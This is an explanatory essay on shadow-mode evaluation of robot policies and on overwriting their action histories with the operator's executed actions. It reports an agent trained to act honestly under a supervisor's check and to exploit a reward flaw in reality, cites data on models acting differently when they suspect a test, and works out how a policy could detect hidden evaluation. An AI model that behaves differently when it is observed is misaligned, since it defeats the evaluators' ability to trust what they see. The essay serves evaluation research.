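# Feeding executed actions to a policy in shadow mode: what it conceals and what it leaves unmeasured

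## Shadow mode and policies that take past actions as input

In robotics, a policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what a robot has observed to its next action. Shadow mode is one way to see how a policy behaves in the real world before letting it control a robot. The policy being evaluated, called the silent policy, receives live sensor data and computes actions. Software logs those actions without carrying them out, while a person or another program, called the real controller, drives the robot.

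Many policies also take an action history as input, so evaluators using shadow mode must decide whose actions go into it. The robot never executes the silent policy's outputs. If the software writes them into the history anyway, the history describes one motion while the sensors measure another, and a policy could infer from the mismatch that it has no control. Evaluators can remove the mismatch by overwriting, which means replacing the policy's actions in the history with the ones the robot carried out. However, overwriting also removes a way for the policy's own errors to feed back into its later actions.

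The parts of this design come from separate literatures on driving software, imitation learning, evaluating policies with data from other controllers, and self-recognition in language models. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the whole design in a learned robot policy, so parts of the argument rely on derivation instead of experimental results.

### How shadow mode works

Picture a delivery robot that a remote operator drives along a pavement while a silent policy runs on the robot's computer. Ten times a second, the same cycle repeats:

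1. The cameras and wheel sensors produce a reading, and the software passes it to both the operator and the silent policy.
2. The operator picks an action and the motors carry it out. This is the executed action.
3. The silent policy computes an action from the same reading. This is the commanded action, and it goes into a log and nowhere else.
4. The robot moves, the surroundings react to the executed action, and the next reading goes to both.

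Developers run a policy in shadow mode to collect the log. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives code for a minimal log, written for controllers of communication networks. For each incoming reading, it stores a timestamp, the actions of both controllers, the cost that a separate safety model predicts for each action, and the difference between the two costs. The code builds the policy's observation from incoming telemetry, with no separate entry for past actions, so there is no choice to make about whose actions to put there.

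Shadow mode's main attraction is safety. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes a virtual automated vehicle that receives real sensor inputs but has no link to the real actuators, while a human or an older automated system drives. This exposes the driving function to real conditions without adding risk. Shadow mode can also run at large scale. Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features this way, as Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. In its letter, Tesla presented the data as showing "how the features would perform in real-world and real-time conditions", but that performance was hypothetical because the features were not controlling the cars. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous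 vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as a shortage of tests that are valid, safe and fast at once.

Shadow mode usually comes late in a sequence of checks. Bista places it after offline evaluation, simulator stress tests and replay in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the specific system), and before a "canary" stage in which the policy controls a small part of the real system. In one example scenario, a network controller reaches the canary stage only after its predicted risk in shadow mode has stayed under a threshold for 48 hours of replay. A good shadow log is therefore often the last evidence developers have before they give the policy any control.

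In the strict sense, a policy in shadow mode receives live inputs but never controls the system, though the term is used a little loosely. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for running a robot-arm policy on recorded demonstrations, without a live robot. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses it for a training method in which a learning agent and an existing controller receive the same state and each propose an action, and the system sometimes executes the agent's action.

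### Why a policy takes past actions as input

The most general reason is hidden state. A single reading rarely contains everything that matters for the next decision: a still image of a rolling cart does not show its speed, and a speedometer does not show position. Theorists model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the true state stays hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. Yang and Nguyen (2021), in *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control*, state the consequence: to act optimally, an agent must condition on its entire history of observations and actions,

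h_t = (o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

They trained agents with memory on pendulum and cart-pole balancing tasks. In a version that gave the agents velocities but no positions, adding the previous action to the input improved performance.

Why actions, when the observations already reflect what those actions did? Omi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic deep-reinforcement-learning algorithm in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, answer with the belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in. In its standard form the update is

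b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ P(o_{t+1} | s′, a_t) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a_t) · b_t(s).

The sum predicts where the system will be after action a_t, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with the new observation. The action enters both, so a policy that lacks it has to guess which action was taken. A trained network does not compute this formula explicitly, but it has to approximate something like it to act well. The formula also implies, though Omi and colleagues had no reason to say so, that in shadow mode a_t has to be the action that moved the robot. If a_t was never executed, the sum predicts the result of a movement the robot did not make.

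Actuator delay is a more concrete reason to include past actions in the input. If the delivery robot's motors respond 0.3 seconds after a command and a new command is sent every 0.1 seconds, the last three commands have not yet taken effect and no sensor shows them. The same sensor readings can therefore be followed by quite different motion, depending on those commands. Bista lists this symptom among common design mistakes and recommends giving the policy several recent observations or a network with memory. Adding the last three commands is more direct, since they are exactly the missing information.

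Smoothness penalties are another reason to give a policy its past actions. Designers often penalise jerky control during training because it wears out hardware and unsettles passengers, and Bista's example reward subtracts a smoothness penalty. If that penalty depends on the change from one action to the next, the best action depends on the previous one, so the policy needs the previous action as an input.

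Not all policies take past actions as input. Omi and colleagues say that most reinforcement-learning algorithms with memory used only the sequence of observations. Such a policy has no action history to overwrite, so this form of the problem does not arise.

### Two feedback paths

A policy runs in closed loop when its actions change what it observes next, and in open loop when they do not. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) gives a clear example of closed loop in the CARLA driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the policy receives a camera frame, and the simulator applies the policy's action and advances to the next frame. The policy's car is alone on the road, so everything it observes follows from its own earlier actions.

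The physical loop is the route from action through the world to the next observation, and every form of shadow mode cuts it. If the silent policy commands the delivery robot to brake and the operator does not brake, the next camera image comes from a robot that kept rolling. *Overview of HAD validation and passive HAD* (Koenig, Witzlsperger and colleagues, 2018), a paper on highly automated driving (HAD), calls this the "open loop problem" and proposes closing the loop with a simulation built from the recorded scene. Wang describes the same difficulty with detected objects. Their positions are relative to the real vehicle, so the virtual vehicle cannot use the detections directly once its state differs from the real one's.

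A policy with an action history has another feedback path, the action-history loop, which does not pass through the world. Each action the policy outputs goes into its history, which is part of the input for its next action. This loop can stay closed while the physical loop is open. If the software records the silent policy's own commands in the history, each command still influences the next one, although the robot never moves in response. Overwriting those commands with the executed actions cuts this loop too.

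Cutting the physical loop also makes the shadow log off-policy, meaning that the actions of a controller other than the evaluated policy produced the data. On-policy data come from the evaluated policy's own actions. The situations in a shadow log can therefore differ from those the policy would reach if it were in control. How often each situation occurs under a given controller is called that controller's state distribution. A cautious driver and a hurried one, for example, will record different scenes on the same street. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) maps such a difference for a driving policy in simulation. When the policy drove, it often reached combinations of state and action that the logs of human drivers hardly covered.

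### Three possible histories

The policy's input history can take three forms, depending on which of the two loops are closed. In deployment, it contains the policy's own actions and observations of their consequences. In plain shadow mode, it contains the policy's commands, but the observations show the consequences of the real controller's actions. With overwriting, it contains the real controller's actions and observations of their consequences.

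A small invented example gives these numbers. The operator drives the delivery robot at a steady 1.0 m/s. At each step of 0.1 seconds the silent policy commands a speed c_t that depends only on the last speed in its action history, a_{t−1}:

c_t = 0.9 · a_{t−1} + 0.08.

The same rule can be written as c_t = a_{t−1} + 0.1 · (0.80 − a_{t−1}), which shows that at every step the policy closes a tenth of the gap between the recorded speed and 0.80 m/s. The policy drives more slowly than the operator, with some smoothing.

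If the evaluator overwrites the history, the last recorded speed is always 1.0, and the policy proposes 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.08 = 0.98 m/s at every step. If the policy's own commands stay in the history, again starting from 1.0, it commands 0.98, then 0.962, then about 0.946. The commanded speed is down to 0.87 after one second and to 0.80, to two decimal places, after five. It stays there because 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.80.

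| | Actions in the history | Consequences in the sensor data | Physical loop | Action-history loop | Commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The policy's | The policy's | Closed | Closed | Settles at 0.80 m/s |
| Plain shadow mode | The policy's | The operator's | Cut | Closed | Settles at 0.80 m/s while the robot moves at 1.0 m/s |
| Overwriting | The operator's | The operator's | Cut | Cut | 0.98 m/s at every step |

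An evaluator who overwrites the policy's action history with the operator's actions would log speed commands 2% slower than the operator's. If the policy controlled the robot, it would go 20% slower than the operator and cover about 48 metres in a minute, compared with the operator's 60.

Plain shadow mode gets the right number here only because the rule ignores every sensor, so the robot's actual speed of 1.0 m/s doesn't affect the policy. The deployment row also assumes that the robot reaches each commanded speed within one step. A policy that also read its wheel sensors would receive 0.80 from its history and 1.0 from its wheels at every step, and its commands could be almost anything. Bista warns of a related fault in training, where a learner gets the dynamics wrong if it assumes that the robot executed its raw action when a safety layer had altered it first. Overwriting at least matches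 the actions the policy receives with their consequences.

### Why an evaluator might hide shadow mode

Developers use a shadow log to infer what the policy would do if it were in control. This assumes the policy responds to a situation the same way whether or not its commands reach the motors. If its behaviour depends on being in control, or on being under test, it may act differently after deployment than it did in the log.

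This can go wrong even if the policy is not acting strategically. For a network trained only on episodes in which the robot did roughly what the network commanded, a history of 0.80 with wheels at 1.0 is unfamiliar input, and the closest thing in its training data may be a robot rolling downhill. The network might then command hard braking for a slope that is not there. The log would contain a fault that would never occur in deployment, and the developers could spend weeks on it.

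The other worry is that a policy capable enough to represent that it is powerless or under evaluation might act on it. Such a policy might be careful while somebody checks its outputs and less careful once it drives, so the log would show safer behavior than the deployment. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models control simulated robots, gives some reason to take this seriously in robot control. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others, although the paper finds no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. Those models did control their robots, so the figures don't show how a model would react to finding itself without control.

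For a small network that turns camera images into steering angles, avoiding unfamiliar input is probably the better reason to overwrite the action history with executed actions. Deliberately hiding shadow mode from the policy matters more as developers use general-purpose models to control robots, since such a model may have read about shadow mode and could recognise that its action history does not match the robot's motion.

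## How executed actions replace the policy's own commands

Overwriting adds a few lines to the shadow-mode cycle. Once the policy's command is in the log, the software reads what the real controller did and puts that into the policy's history, in the place where the command would otherwise have gone:

```
at every step t:
    o = read_sensors()
    c = policy(o, history, memory)     # the silent policy's command
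    log(t, o, c)                       # c goes nowhere else
    e = read_executed_action(t)        # what the real controller did
    a = convert(e)                     # into the policy's action format
    history.append(a)                  # in deployment: append(c)
    memory = advance(memory, o, a)     # in deployment: advance(memory, o, c)
```

The executed action for step t has to enter the history after the policy computes its own command for that step and before step t + 1. If it entered earlier, the policy could copy the action that evaluators want to compare with its command. The policy would run on a history missing its newest entry if the action arrived late.

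### Where a policy keeps its past actions

The simplest design has a single input for the previous action. comma.ai has used this design in openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*, comma.ai began feeding the driving model its previous predicted curvature (how tightly the path bends), which made its steering smoother and its predictions in and around curves more precise. This prediction may differ from what the car did. To feed executed actions to such a model in shadow mode, an evaluator would replace the predicted curvature with the curvature that the human driver steered.

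A policy's formal definition can include an input that the network lacks, so it's worth checking the network itself. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025), a paper from comma.ai, defines the policy's history as past observations and past actions. However, the inputs the paper lists for the part of the network that handles time are image features from the last two seconds. A network with only those inputs receives no past actions, so there are none to replace with executed ones.

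Other designs store past actions where they are harder to access. The rest of this list is derived from how the designs work, not from shadow-mode experiments.

A recurrent network condenses everything it has received into a hidden state m, a set of numbers that it updates at every step:

m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}), c_t = g(m_t).

If the software has supplied the executed action as a_{t−1} since the first step, the evaluator has nothing more to replace, though m_t still carries traces of the computation behind the policy's own command. Replacement is harder if the policy first ran in plain shadow mode, because its old commands are blended into m, with no separate entries to edit. If one number in m is a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step, an old command still has 35% of its original weight after ten steps and takes 44 steps to fall below 1%. A trained network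 can retain information for much longer. The reliable fix is to reset m and run the recorded observations and executed actions through f from the beginning.

A transformer receives its history as a sequence of tokens, with one or more tokens for each action. The software usually caches the vectors (keys and values) that each layer computed for earlier tokens so that it can reuse them. Changing an action in the token list doesn't update these vectors, so the network would keep using the old command. The evaluator has to cut the cache back to the last observation, append the tokens of the executed action and run the network over them. If a correction arrives several steps late, the evaluator also has to discard everything cached after the corrected action, because those vectors depend on the old command. Vectors from before the corrected action remain valid as long as tokens attend only to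 earlier ones.

Some policies output a chunk of future actions and work through it before planning again. Suppose the delivery robot's policy plans ten speeds, one second's worth, and the operator brakes after the third. The evaluator can write the three executed speeds into the history but has nothing to replace the other seven with, because the operator has not driven them yet. The policy planned those seven for a robot that did not brake. If the evaluator discards them and has the policy replan at every step, the log contains the first action of ten fresh plans, though in deployment the robot would have followed one plan for the whole second. Keeping the old plan preserves the policy's usual replanning interval, but the logged commands don't account for where the operator has taken the robot.

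Policies built on language models may also write out reasoning before they act, and that text may stay in their input. If a policy wrote that it would brake for a cyclist and the operator then drove on, replacing the action leaves the sentence about braking next to a record of steady speed. Deleting past reasoning removes the contradiction, but the resulting input is familiar to the policy only if its training also dropped old reasoning. Rewriting the text to match the operator's action means inventing reasons the policy never produced. Deletion seems the better choice, and an evaluator who plans to use shadow mode could train the policy with past reasoning deleted.

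### Getting the executed action right

The operator and the policy may act in different units. In Goff and colleagues' work, an action is a desired curvature and a desired acceleration, while a human driver turns a wheel and presses pedals. At low speed, the curvature is tan(δ)/L, where δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart and the front wheels are turned by 5 degrees, the curvature is about 0.032 per metre, and the car follows a circle with a radius of about 31 metres.

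Evaluators can also estimate the executed actions from the vehicle's motion. Goff and colleagues use a vehicle model that turns actions into positions and orientations, accounting for effects such as wind and delayed steering, and they invert it to estimate which actions would produce a given path. Some policies output waypoints, a series of positions for the vehicle to reach. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) uses a vehicle model to convert throttle, steering and brake into waypoints. The paper does this to compare policies on the same benchmarks, but the conversion would also work for overwriting a policy's waypoints with executed actions. Because waypoints lie in the future, a live system can only extrapolate them from the driver's current controls, which the driver may change a moment later.

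Timestamp errors can make the overwritten history as incoherent as the one it replaced. If an operator steers left at 3.0 seconds and the robot begins to turn at 3.3, but the operator's messages are timestamped 0.4 seconds late, the history shows the command at 3.4, after the turn has begun. The delay between command and response also varies between vehicles. comma.ai estimated it live on customers' cars, first in shadow mode, and *openpilot 0.10* reports that the estimates settled on different values for different cars. An evaluator who uses a single fixed delay to reconstruct commands from a car's motion would therefore place them at the wrong time on some cars.

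Signals also arrive at different rates. The *comma steering control* dataset interpolates all its signals to a common time, which works well for recorded data. In a live run, interpolation would need a reading from just after the current moment, which doesn't exist yet. If an operator's joystick reports fifty times a second and the policy acts ten times a second, each entry has to combine five readings. For speeds, averaging is sensible because it preserves the distance covered.

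Sometimes the operator takes an action the policy cannot output. If the policy's top speed is 1.0 m/s and the operator drives at 1.4 m/s, the evaluator can enter 1.4 in the policy's action history, a value the policy has never received, or clip it to 1.0, which contradicts the wheel sensor readings. The same choice comes up when a policy picks from a few fixed steering angles, or when a driver pulls a handbrake for which the policy has no output. It is safer to exclude these stretches from the evaluation, along with later steps whose history still includes them.

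The executed action can be recorded as what the real controller commanded or as what the actuator measurably did, and the two can differ a lot. The comma steering control dataset lists the steering torque that the software requested, the torque after rate limits, and the sideways acceleration that followed, with the rate-limited torque recommended as the input for predicting the car's response. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot, which has a motor delay of 0.3 seconds, lowers the speed command from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s. After 0.2 seconds, the command history contains the 0.5, so a policy that receives it can work out that the robot is about to slow down. If the policy receives only measured speeds, which are all still 1.0, it may command a slowdown that the operator has already ordered.

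The evaluator should use the same signal that the policy's history contained during training. For most policies that is the command, because a network trained on its own outputs or on logged commands has learned how the robot responds to them. When a human is steering, there may be no separate command to record, and the measured wheel angle is the nearest equivalent.

### Overwriting in driving software

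Driving software already does something similar to make handovers smooth, not to conceal anything. A driver-assistance system has to take over from a human many times a day, and it can't do so smoothly if its internal state doesn't match how the car has been driven.

openpilot's speed planner is a clear example. comma.ai publishes a version of it as *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*. In every cycle, the planner computes a series of future speeds and accelerations, reads off the values 0.05 seconds ahead and saves them as the starting point for the next cycle. That is an action-history loop. While the system is not engaged, or the driver controls the speed, the code sets the desired speed to the car's actual speed and the desired acceleration to its actual acceleration, so the driver's actions replace the planner's own earlier plan. It also stops penalising changes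 from the previous acceleration.

The planner clips the acceleration to its own limits before storing it, "to prevent large accelerations when becoming active", according to a comment in the code. In the planner's standard mode, the upper limit is 1.2 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s, so if a driver accelerates at 2.5 m/s² at that speed, the planner stores 1.2. Clipping helps make the takeover smooth, but in a shadow evaluation the stored value would not match the car's actual acceleration. In openpilot 0.10, comma.ai later removed the optimisation step used in this kind of planning from all steering and from speed control in experimental mode.

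Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, has the same problem with stored plans. It plans a new trajectory in each cycle and has to choose where that trajectory starts. In autopilot mode it normally starts from a point on the previous trajectory, about 0.1 seconds ahead. Otherwise, small errors in locating and steering the car would make each plan start slightly off the last one, and the car would jerk. If the car is not in autopilot mode or has strayed too far from the old plan, Apollo discards the old trajectory and starts from the car's actual state, projected forward by a short time if the car is moving. Discarding the old trajectory is a working precedent for throwing away the unexecuted part of a policy's action chunk.

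### Windup and idle controllers

Control engineers encountered the problem long before learned policies existed. Many industrial controllers add up their past errors into a sum called the integral, so that a small persistent error eventually produces a strong response. If the actuator is at its limit, the error persists whatever the controller does and the integral keeps growing, which engineers call windup. When the error changes sign, the integral takes a long time to shrink, and the controller overshoots badly.

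One remedy feeds the difference between the two signals back to the integral. Write v for the controller's output, u for the signal that reached the actuator and e for the error. With the feedback path that Calerga's *PID Windup* describes, the integral I changes at the rate

dI/dt = (K/T_i) · e + (1/T_t) · (u − v),

where K and T_i set the controller's normal response and T_t sets how quickly v follows u. The same equation works for a controller that is switched off, with u as whatever the other controller sends. Take a speed controller with a target of 1.0 m/s that sits idle while an operator drives at 0.8. With K/T_i = 0.5 and an output in volts, the error of 0.2 adds 0.1 volts to the integral every second. After a minute that makes 6 volts, and the robot would lurch forward when the controller took over. With the extra term and T_t = 0.5 seconds, the idle controller's output settles just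 0.05 volts above the operator's. Engineers call such a handover a bumpless transfer.

Kinnaert, Hanus and Henrotte (1987) gave a general method for designing controllers that account for any discrepancy between what they output and what the process receives. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviewed several ad hoc remedies and gave a general procedure that unifies them. Hanus and Bogaerts (2001) point out that the first method doesn't require the designer to know in advance how the actuator distorts the command if the actual signal can be measured afterwards. Similarly, overwriting the policy's commands doesn't require anyone to predict what the operator will do, as long as the software can read the operator's actions.

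The closest relative of an overwritten action history is the observer, a running simulation of the machine inside the controller:

dx̂/dt = A·x̂ + B·u + K·(y − ŷ).

Here x̂ is the estimated state, the term with u predicts the effect of the action, and the last term corrects the prediction using the gap between the measured output y and the predicted output ŷ. (K is a different constant from the one above.) The belief update for hidden states has the same structure. In slides for a control course at KTH in Stockholm, Johansson explains that the simulation stops matching reality when u is the controller's intended output and the actuator has hit its limit. The remedy is to give the observer the limited signal, which in shadow mode is the operator's action.

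Yamé and Kinnaert describe a scheme that puts strong feedback around each idle controller and forces its output to follow the signal the process receives. This works very well for a smooth takeover, but it would make a shadow log useless because the logged commands would be copies of the operator's. Correcting an observer or an action history changes only the controller's information about the past and leaves it free to propose a different command, though a policy that stays close to its last recorded action will still tend towards the operator's commands.

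The control literature also shows that a controller can have an accurate record of past actions and still behave badly once it is in charge. Hanus and Peng (1992) had to modify the 1987 method before it could handle controllers with a time delay. Hippe and Roppenecker, in *Alternative observer-based compensator design for robust asymptotic disturbance rejection*, note that feeding the limited signal to the observer is not enough to stabilise some controllers with a built-in model of the disturbance. Olsson, in *On Hazards of Using Fundamental Anti-Windup Technique for H2 State-Space Controllers*, found that relying on this fix alone can lead to severely degraded control and even sustained oscillations. These results concern controllers that are driving a machine with limited actuators, so they don't carry over directly to a silent policy.

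### The engineering case for overwriting

Even a developer with no interest in hiding shadow mode has good reasons to overwrite the policy's commands, including that the history then matches the sensor readings. Whether that history is also familiar to the policy depends on its training. A policy trained to imitate human drivers had human actions in its history throughout training, so overwriting restores the kind of input it learned from. This history may be more familiar than the one it would get in deployment, which would contain its own past actions. For a policy trained in simulation on its own actions, the overwritten history is still physically coherent, but the operator's style may be new.

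The invented speed rule from the delivery robot example shows the effect on a takeover. If the policy takes control after five seconds of plain shadow mode, the commanded speed drops from the operator's 1.0 m/s to 0.80 m/s within a tenth of a second. That is a deceleration of 2 m/s², a hard jolt for a small robot. With overwriting, the first command is 0.98 m/s and the deceleration is 0.2 m/s². The robot still slows to 0.80 m/s, but over several seconds. The smooth start is not evidence either way about whether 0.80 m/s is a good speed.

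### When the policy also learns from the log

So far the silent policy has stayed fixed. Developers may also want to train it on the shadow log, and then it matters a great deal which action they store with each outcome. The relevant theory comes from Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task by its states s, its actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Their Modified-Action MDP adds one element,

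P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, P_A is just the policy. With a supervisor who sometimes intervenes, P_A is a mixture of the policy's choices and the supervisor's.

Shadow mode fits Langlois and Everitt's definition as an extreme case, though they don't discuss it. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the real controller picks action a in state s. Then P_A(a | π, s) = β(a | s) for every policy π, because π has no influence on what the robot does. The consequences depend on the learning algorithm's objective. The shadow-mode results below are derived from Langlois and Everitt's propositions.

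An algorithm that maximises reward directly, such as an evolution strategy, tries out policies and keeps those that receive the most reward. In shadow mode, every policy has the same expected total reward, because the rewards come from the actions of the real controller, β. Any difference in score between two policies is therefore noise, and the algorithm has no signal to learn from.

This changes if the log determines whether the policy gets control later and training also counts the rewards from that later period. One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments is close to this. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and in both places it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, honest completion earns 2 and the exploit earns 3. But a supervisor first checks what the policy would do in simulation and, if it would exploit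 the flaw there, aborts the real task for a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to complete the task honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action, exploited the flaw in both places, and the supervisor caught it.

Q-learning behaves differently because it looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

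Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ].

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. This equation does not include P_A. Langlois and Everitt prove that its solution is the optimal policy for the unmodified task, in which the agent's own choices take effect. So a silent policy that learns this way from executed actions has the right objective, which is to drive well when it is in control.

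Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning converges requires the log to contain every action in every state infinitely often. In shadow mode, only the real controller can supply those examples, because the policy's commands never reach the motors, including the random ones that learners usually use to explore. If a careful operator never drives close to the kerb, the policy's estimate of the value of doing so stays at its initial value, and the policy may prefer that action for that reason alone. Importance weights, which correct a log for the difference between two controllers, need the same coverage.

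A third kind of algorithm replaces the best next action in the Bellman equation with the next action the system executed. Langlois and Everitt call the result the empirical policy value and show that it equals the value of the policy that the environment follows in practice. In shadow mode that policy is β. Q(s, a) therefore measures how well things go if the robot does a now and the operator drives from then on, which is not the silent policy's own performance.

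They can still be useful for training. Langlois and Everitt show that, in general, a policy that picks the best action by its own empirical values may not exist, because changing the policy changes the values. In shadow mode the values don't depend on the policy, so this problem doesn't arise. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that picking the action with the highest value in each state gives a policy at least as good as the operator if the values are exact for every action, but a shadow log rarely provides such values.

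All of this assumes that the log stores each outcome with the executed action. Suppose a programmer stores it with the silent policy's command instead. The delivery robot approaches an obstacle, where braking loses 1 point for the delay and driving on loses 10 for a collision. The operator brakes 95% of the time, and the policy's commands are independent of the operator's choice. The average outcome is then 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45, whatever the policy commanded.

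| | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | −1 | −10 |
| Learned from executed actions | −1 | −10 |
| Learned from commanded actions | −1.45 | −1.45 |

The log with the wrong label contains many cases in which the policy commanded "drive on" and nothing bad happened, because the operator braked. The same problem arises in longer tasks. If the learner applies the Bellman optimality equation to such a log, every command in a state gets the same value, which is the operator's average result from that state onwards. Equal values are correct in shadow mode, where the commands have no effect, but they are dangerously wrong once the policy takes control.

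Storing the command is sometimes right. Langlois and Everitt discuss a small grid world in which an agent can drink whisky for a quick reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning on executed actions ignores this effect and produces an agent that drinks. With intended actions in the log, the randomness would count as part of the environment, and the agent would learn to avoid the whisky. Intended actions are the right label when the interference will continue in deployment, as with a worn motor. That reason does not apply to shadow mode, because the operator will be gone in deployment.

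In a real log, the operator's and the policy's choices are unlikely to be independent, since both react to the same scene and the recorded state may omit something that both detected. This can make the error harder to spot. Suppose the operator brakes 99% of the time when the policy commands braking and 80% of the time when it commands "drive on". The learned values are then −1.09 for braking and −2.8 for driving on. The result looks plausible because braking is correctly ranked higher, but the learned value for driving on understates the penalty for driving into an obstacle by more than two thirds.

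## What the replacement hides and what the policy can still notice

A policy with an action history can check whether its recorded actions explain how the robot moved. In plain shadow mode, they don't. After five seconds, the delivery robot's policy is commanding 0.80 m/s while the operator drives at 1.0 m/s. Over a 0.1-second step, the recorded command should move the robot 0.08 metres, but the wheel sensors measure about 0.10. Replacing the recorded commands with the operator's closes this gap, but it also fills the history with actions the policy did not choose, which a policy with enough memory might detect. Nobody seems to have measured either cue in a robot policy in shadow mode, but basic probability gives their rough size for the invented robot.

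### The motion mismatch that overwriting removes

Suppose the sensor error in each step is random, independent of the other steps, and has a standard deviation σ of 0.01 metres. There are two hypotheses: either the recorded commands drove the robot, or something else drove it at 1.0 m/s. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give a measurement is the evidence, in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If something else is driving, the average evidence for that from each step is

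(Δv · Δt)² / (2σ²) = 0.02² / (2 × 0.01²) = 2 nats,

where Δv is the difference between the recorded and the actual speed and Δt is the length of a step. Five steps give 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Half a second of driving is enough.

A real policy would need somewhat longer. Its commands start at 1.0 and take time to drift down to 0.80, so the gap is small at first, and the total doesn't pass 10 nats until 1.6 seconds after plain shadow mode begins. The policy also wouldn't know in advance how fast the other driver goes. If it assumes only that this speed typically differs from its own command by 0.2 m/s, the five steps give about 8 nats, or odds of 3,000 to 1. The policy may also start out strongly expecting to be in control. If only one run in a million happens without control, 10 nats are not enough to overturn that expectation, and the policy needs two more steps.

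Lanillos and colleagues gave a real robot a calculation of this form. In *Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020), a humanoid robot waves its arm in front of a mirror while a network predicts where the hand should appear in the camera image. At every step, the algorithm adds

−½ (eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e + ln det Σ + n ln 2π)

to a running total, where e is the prediction error, Σ is its expected variance and n is the number of measured quantities. Squared error divided by variance is also what drives the delivery robot's result. A separate classifier adds the logarithm of the probability that the motion in the image depends on the arm's movement. Large errors pull the total down, and if it stays high, the robot identifies the movement as its own. The paper reports that this worked reliably for telling the robot's mirror image from another robot or a person.

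If an evaluator ran that algorithm in shadow mode and overwrote its record of past actions, the algorithm would attribute the operator's movements to itself, because the recorded actions would predict them. Likewise, with 1.0 in the delivery robot's history, both hypotheses predict 0.10 metres per step, so no number of measurements can distinguish them. Only the evaluator's errors could reveal the replacement. If the conversion from the operator's controls is 2% off, the measured movement differs from the prediction by 0.002 metres per step. This gives 0.02 nats of evidence per step, which adds up to 10 nats in 50 seconds. Wheel slip and tyre wear cause larger gaps, so a policy that has driven real robots should find this one unremarkable.

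### Action surprise

The policy can also compare the recorded actions with what it would have done. Action surprise is −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability (or, for continuous actions, the probability density) that the policy gave to the recorded action a. Suppose the policy's predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation s of 0.1 m/s. The history says 1.0 and the policy predicted 0.98. The surprise exceeds that of the policy's most probable action by

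(a − μ)² / (2s²) = 0.02² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.02 nats,

where μ is the predicted action. This is also the average evidence per step against "I chose these actions" if the operator smooths and varies the speed exactly as the policy does but aims for 1.0 m/s instead of 0.80. At that rate, the policy needs 50 seconds to collect 10 nats.

The evaluator's improvement from 2 nats to 0.02 comes entirely from a smaller disagreement between the policy and the operator, not from action surprise being an inherently weaker cue. Sensor noise of 0.01 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds is equivalent to 0.1 m/s, the same as the policy's spread, so both formulas give 50 · Δv² nats in this example. In plain shadow mode, the policy's speed had drifted 0.20 m/s from the operator's. Overwriting returns it to the operator's speed at every step, which leaves a difference of only 0.02 m/s.

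Both cues grow with the square of the disagreement:

| Disagreement (m/s) | Evidence per step (nats) | Time to reach 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 seconds |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 8 seconds |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 seconds |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.48 | 11.5 | one step |

The last row shows the operator braking from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s for a dog that the policy has not detected. This single step gives as much evidence as almost a minute of quiet driving. A normal distribution exaggerates the effect because it gives large deviations almost no probability. If the policy instead assigns 1% probability to a sudden change to any speed between 0 and 1 m/s, the braking still gives about 6 nats of evidence, or 400 to 1, in a tenth of a second.

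Overwriting the policy's actions is least effective at hiding the replacement during the largest differences between the two controllers, which are the moments evaluators care about. If the software saves the policy's predicted distribution along with each command, evaluators can later compute action surprise from the log and check which stretches followed a large jump.

An operator can also stand out by being too predictable. Suppose the policy samples its actions, so that in deployment its history would scatter around its predictions by 0.1 m/s, and the operator scatters by only 0.05. With the same difference of 0.02 m/s in the average, the evidence is

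ln(0.1/0.05) + (0.05² + 0.02²)/(2 × 0.1²) − ½ ≈ 0.34 nats per step,

which is 17 times as much as before and reaches 10 nats in three seconds. The individual actions are less surprising than the policy's own would be, and a long run of them is improbable for that reason. A very precise policy has a similar problem. With a spread of 0.02 m/s instead of 0.1, and an operator who varies just as little, the original difference in average speed gives 0.5 nats per step.

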